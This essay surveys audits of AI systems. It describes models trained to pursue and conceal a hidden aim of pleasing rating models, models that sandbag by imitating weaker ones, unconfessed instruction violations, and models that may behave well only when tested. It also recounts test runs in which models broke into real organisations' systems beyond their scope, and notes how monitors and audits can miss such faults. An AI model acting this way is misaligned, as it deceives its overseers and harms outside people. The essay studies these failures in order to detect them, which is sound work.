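Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, ran such a test at Anthropic. They gave a model documents describing errors in the rating models that developers use in training, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the rating model. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.

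Four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with an AI model that had a hidden aim. Three teams could examine the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

Since only one team had restricted access, its failure may partly reflect skill or luck. The task was also easier than a real audit would be, because the training data included documents about the errors the model exploited. When a flaw arises by accident, the training data may contain no such documents.

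Anthropic researchers later gave the same problem to an AI agent, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The agent found the hidden aim in 13 percent of its attempts, or 42 percent when a second agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. Software can easily repeat an attempt. If attempts were independent, five of them would have a 50 percent chance of including at least one correct answer, but someone would still have to identify it.

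*AuditBench* (2026) extends the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to help an AI auditor. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from examples. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted flaw may therefore be far too high for another.

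Auditors have more trouble when a model hides an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some of five models to underperform on purpose, and another team tried to identify which ones. The second team couldn't do so reliably, because a strong model that imitates a weak one gives the same answers as a weak one. Training the models on a single correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an auditor who treated any improvement as proof of concealment would have falsely accused some of them.

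### Training models to report their own violations

A model could also report its own violations. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After a version of GPT-5 answered a request, they asked it for a separate confession listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it had followed them. Another AI model scored the confession for honesty alone. The score didn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly waives penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes.

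Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 percent of cases. That percentage is of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher and depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it had broken them in 20 percent of cases, confessions would have revealed 78 percent of the violations, but at 8 percent they would have revealed only 45 percent.

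Most of the missed violations seem to have come from confusion rather than deceit. A model that has misread an instruction will report that it complied, and rewarding honesty can't change that. Hospital incident reports likewise miss errors that staff didn't recognize. The scoring model must also distinguish an honest confession from one that is merely plausible, which becomes more difficult as the tasks get harder.

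In an office, a chatbot's confession would first reach its user. A note that the model never opened three of its sources would help a careful analyst, but a careless one could delete the note before sending the report to the manager.

### What outside reviewers can see

The flaws in a model that a company is about to use were not planted, so an outside reviewer has no list of them to check its findings against. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own assessments of the danger its models pose. Anthropic gave METR unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with staff for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its later pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

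In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. The commentary also says that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological misuse.

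Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with the rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk from the next, more capable model.

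The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. The examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with the same expertise but only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

This was a fairly light review, based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say the company's comments led to small changes but didn't alter any conclusion.

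Private evidence can also reassure a reviewer. METR (2026) reviewed a February 2026 report about whether Anthropic's models could dangerously automate AI research, and said it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version after the review. METR (2026) separately reviewed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and treated weeks of use without a major incident as evidence in the model's favor. That is reasonable evidence against frequent, visible harm, but much weaker evidence against harm that nobody would notice.

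Tests of behavior can also mislead a reviewer if a model behaves well only when tested. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage assessment in March arose from this possibility. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

### More access, and less that reviewers can publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR used this kind of access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic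 had set as an early warning.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redacted information could help rival developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say when a finding depended on redacted material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations. Like Goldman's novice, the public must choose whether to trust an expert whose evidence it can't assess.

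According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these assessments, although AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. It therefore avoids the most obvious problem with Gujarat's factory auditors, who depended on the factories for fees. But a reviewer that relies on voluntary access could still lose that access by offending a company.

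In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that there is much to audit yet. She argues that AI companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model's good score on an alignment test may mean only that it learned in training to pass the test. If Cotra is right, publishing the evidence is more useful than certifying a company's conclusion, because other researchers can then debate what the evidence means.

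Preparing evidence for an outsider can expose a fault before the outsider reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. A testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed some relevant records, and it found a fourth incident among the missed records, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

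The company then searched roughly 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding those four is only weak evidence that the search works, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

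An outside tester can also observe violations directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities by the UK AI Security Institute. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which it no longer does by default in such tests. It published its own account in August, more than two months before Anthropic's analysis.

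### Asking staff to explain their work

All of these audits examine a model or a company's claims about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes auditing the people who build the models instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Anthropic also reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. That person can approve the result without understanding it. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

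In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and ask the people responsible to explain it. They choose some work because it is important or shows signs of hasty review, and some at random to estimate how common problems are. A single audit may cover hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results must answer for all of it, no matter how much of it an AI did.

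The auditors first study the code, test results and records of decisions. They then call a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, with too little notice for anyone to learn the material from scratch. Staff may use software to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or compose answers. They must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. For every important question, at least one person in the room must know the answer.

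Staff must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. A team could therefore describe perfectly how it trained its model and pass the audit, even if the model has a hidden aim like the one Marks and colleagues planted.

Auditors give one of three grades:

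| Grade | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can explain every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important area, or one left by a departed colleague | A deadline to close the gap |
| Failure | A serious gap in something important, or a pattern of smaller ones | Development and dependent releases stop until auditors confirm that staff have closed the gap |

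After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. If the team doesn't hold the meeting in time, the work stops until it does. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal.

Individuals face no discipline for failing an audit. Bodkin and colleagues hope this will keep people candid, although it may not reassure a researcher whose ignorance has halted a major release. The company has a stronger reason to resist audits, since a rival that skips them can release its model first.

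### The evidence that people are reading less

AI companies don't publish figures on how well staff understand AI-written code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public software projects from 224 organizations. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with recent quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter included between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes.

Regular contributors submitted more code, with a median increase of 183 percent. People still reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, as they had in 2024. But by June 2026, their comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46 percent of the 2024 level for those changes, and to 36 percent for changes with detectable AI use. For accounts that submit huge numbers of changes with automated tools, the share of changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to below 30 percent, though the fall was smaller among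 projects active throughout the period.

If the code nearly tripled while comments per line fell to 46 percent of its earlier level, reviewers wrote about 1.3 times as many comments in total (2.83 × 0.46). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers are spreading a similar effort over far more code. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers have become lazier. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code is cleaner or that automated reviewers now catch the small mistakes. Practices inside AI companies may differ, since public projects include volunteers and hobbyists.

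### Whether a less expert auditor could grade the answers

Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to be as qualified as experts in the subject, and to spend about two weeks learning how the company works. Even so, an auditor will usually know less about a particular experiment than the people who ran it. An auditor with no relevant expertise could recognize silence, evasion or a contradiction between two colleagues, but not a fluent answer that is wrong. In one of the fictional cases that accompany the proposal, a team answers general questions about its design well and fails only on a follow-up question that an auditor would have to know enough to ask.

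The auditor's limits affect how many audits a company needs. Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number required to find at least one failure, on the assumption that auditors recognize every failure they meet. If a share *q* of the work would fail and auditors recognize a share *r* of those failures, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random audits is

1 − (1 − *q* × *r*)ⁿ

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance, if auditors recognize every failure | If they recognize half |
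|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 25% | 9 | 18 |

Halving the auditors' skill roughly doubles the work. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would already take two full-time auditors about three months. That is about 45 hours per audit, compared with about 7 hours of staff time. A company that spends billions on research can afford this, but only if the aim is to detect a widespread decline in understanding. Finding one badly understood experiment among thousands would take far more audits.

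A less expert auditor can do better by asking engineers for predictions. If an engineer says that a program will reject an empty file, the auditor can give it one and see whether it does. The auditor can check the result even without the expertise to predict it. Goldman's novice judges experts in the same way, by seeing whether an eclipse happens when they said it would. Predictions are less useful for questions about why a team chose one design over another, and some experiments are too expensive to repeat.

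Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at an AI company. In the pilot proposed by Bodkin and colleagues, two auditors would grade separately and be expected to agree at least 90 percent of the time, which would show that the grading is consistent but not that it is correct. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no problems, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audit had failed to detect that they didn't. A company could test this with a planted violation, by secretly asking an engineer to present AI-written code that the engineer has never read. If the auditors pass that engineer, their other passes are weak evidence that staff understand their work.

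### Using the method in an ordinary office

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for AI companies but think other organizations could adapt them. A manager could choose a few finished reports at random and ask each author to explain the argument and sources without AI help. This doesn't directly reveal hidden AI use, because an analyst may have studied a chatbot's report closely enough to defend it, and an honest author may have forgotten much of a report written months earlier.

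The method is better at catching unchecked output. Asking an employee what a source says can reveal that they never read sources, even when every citation is correct and a re-check would find no errors.

Suppose a manager asks one question about each of five sources from a report that cites sixty. Suppose also that someone who read the sources answers each question correctly 80 percent of the time, and someone who didn't guesses correctly from the title 30 percent of the time. By looking further into anyone who gets fewer than three right, the manager will catch 84 percent of those who read nothing and wrongly flag 6 percent of those who read everything. That error rate is too high for disciplining anyone but acceptable for deciding whose sources to check. The manager needs to have the five sources open but doesn't need to know the subject.

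Questioning analysts about a report doesn't help detect leaks, because an analyst who pasted the client's sales figures into a chatbot may understand those figures perfectly.
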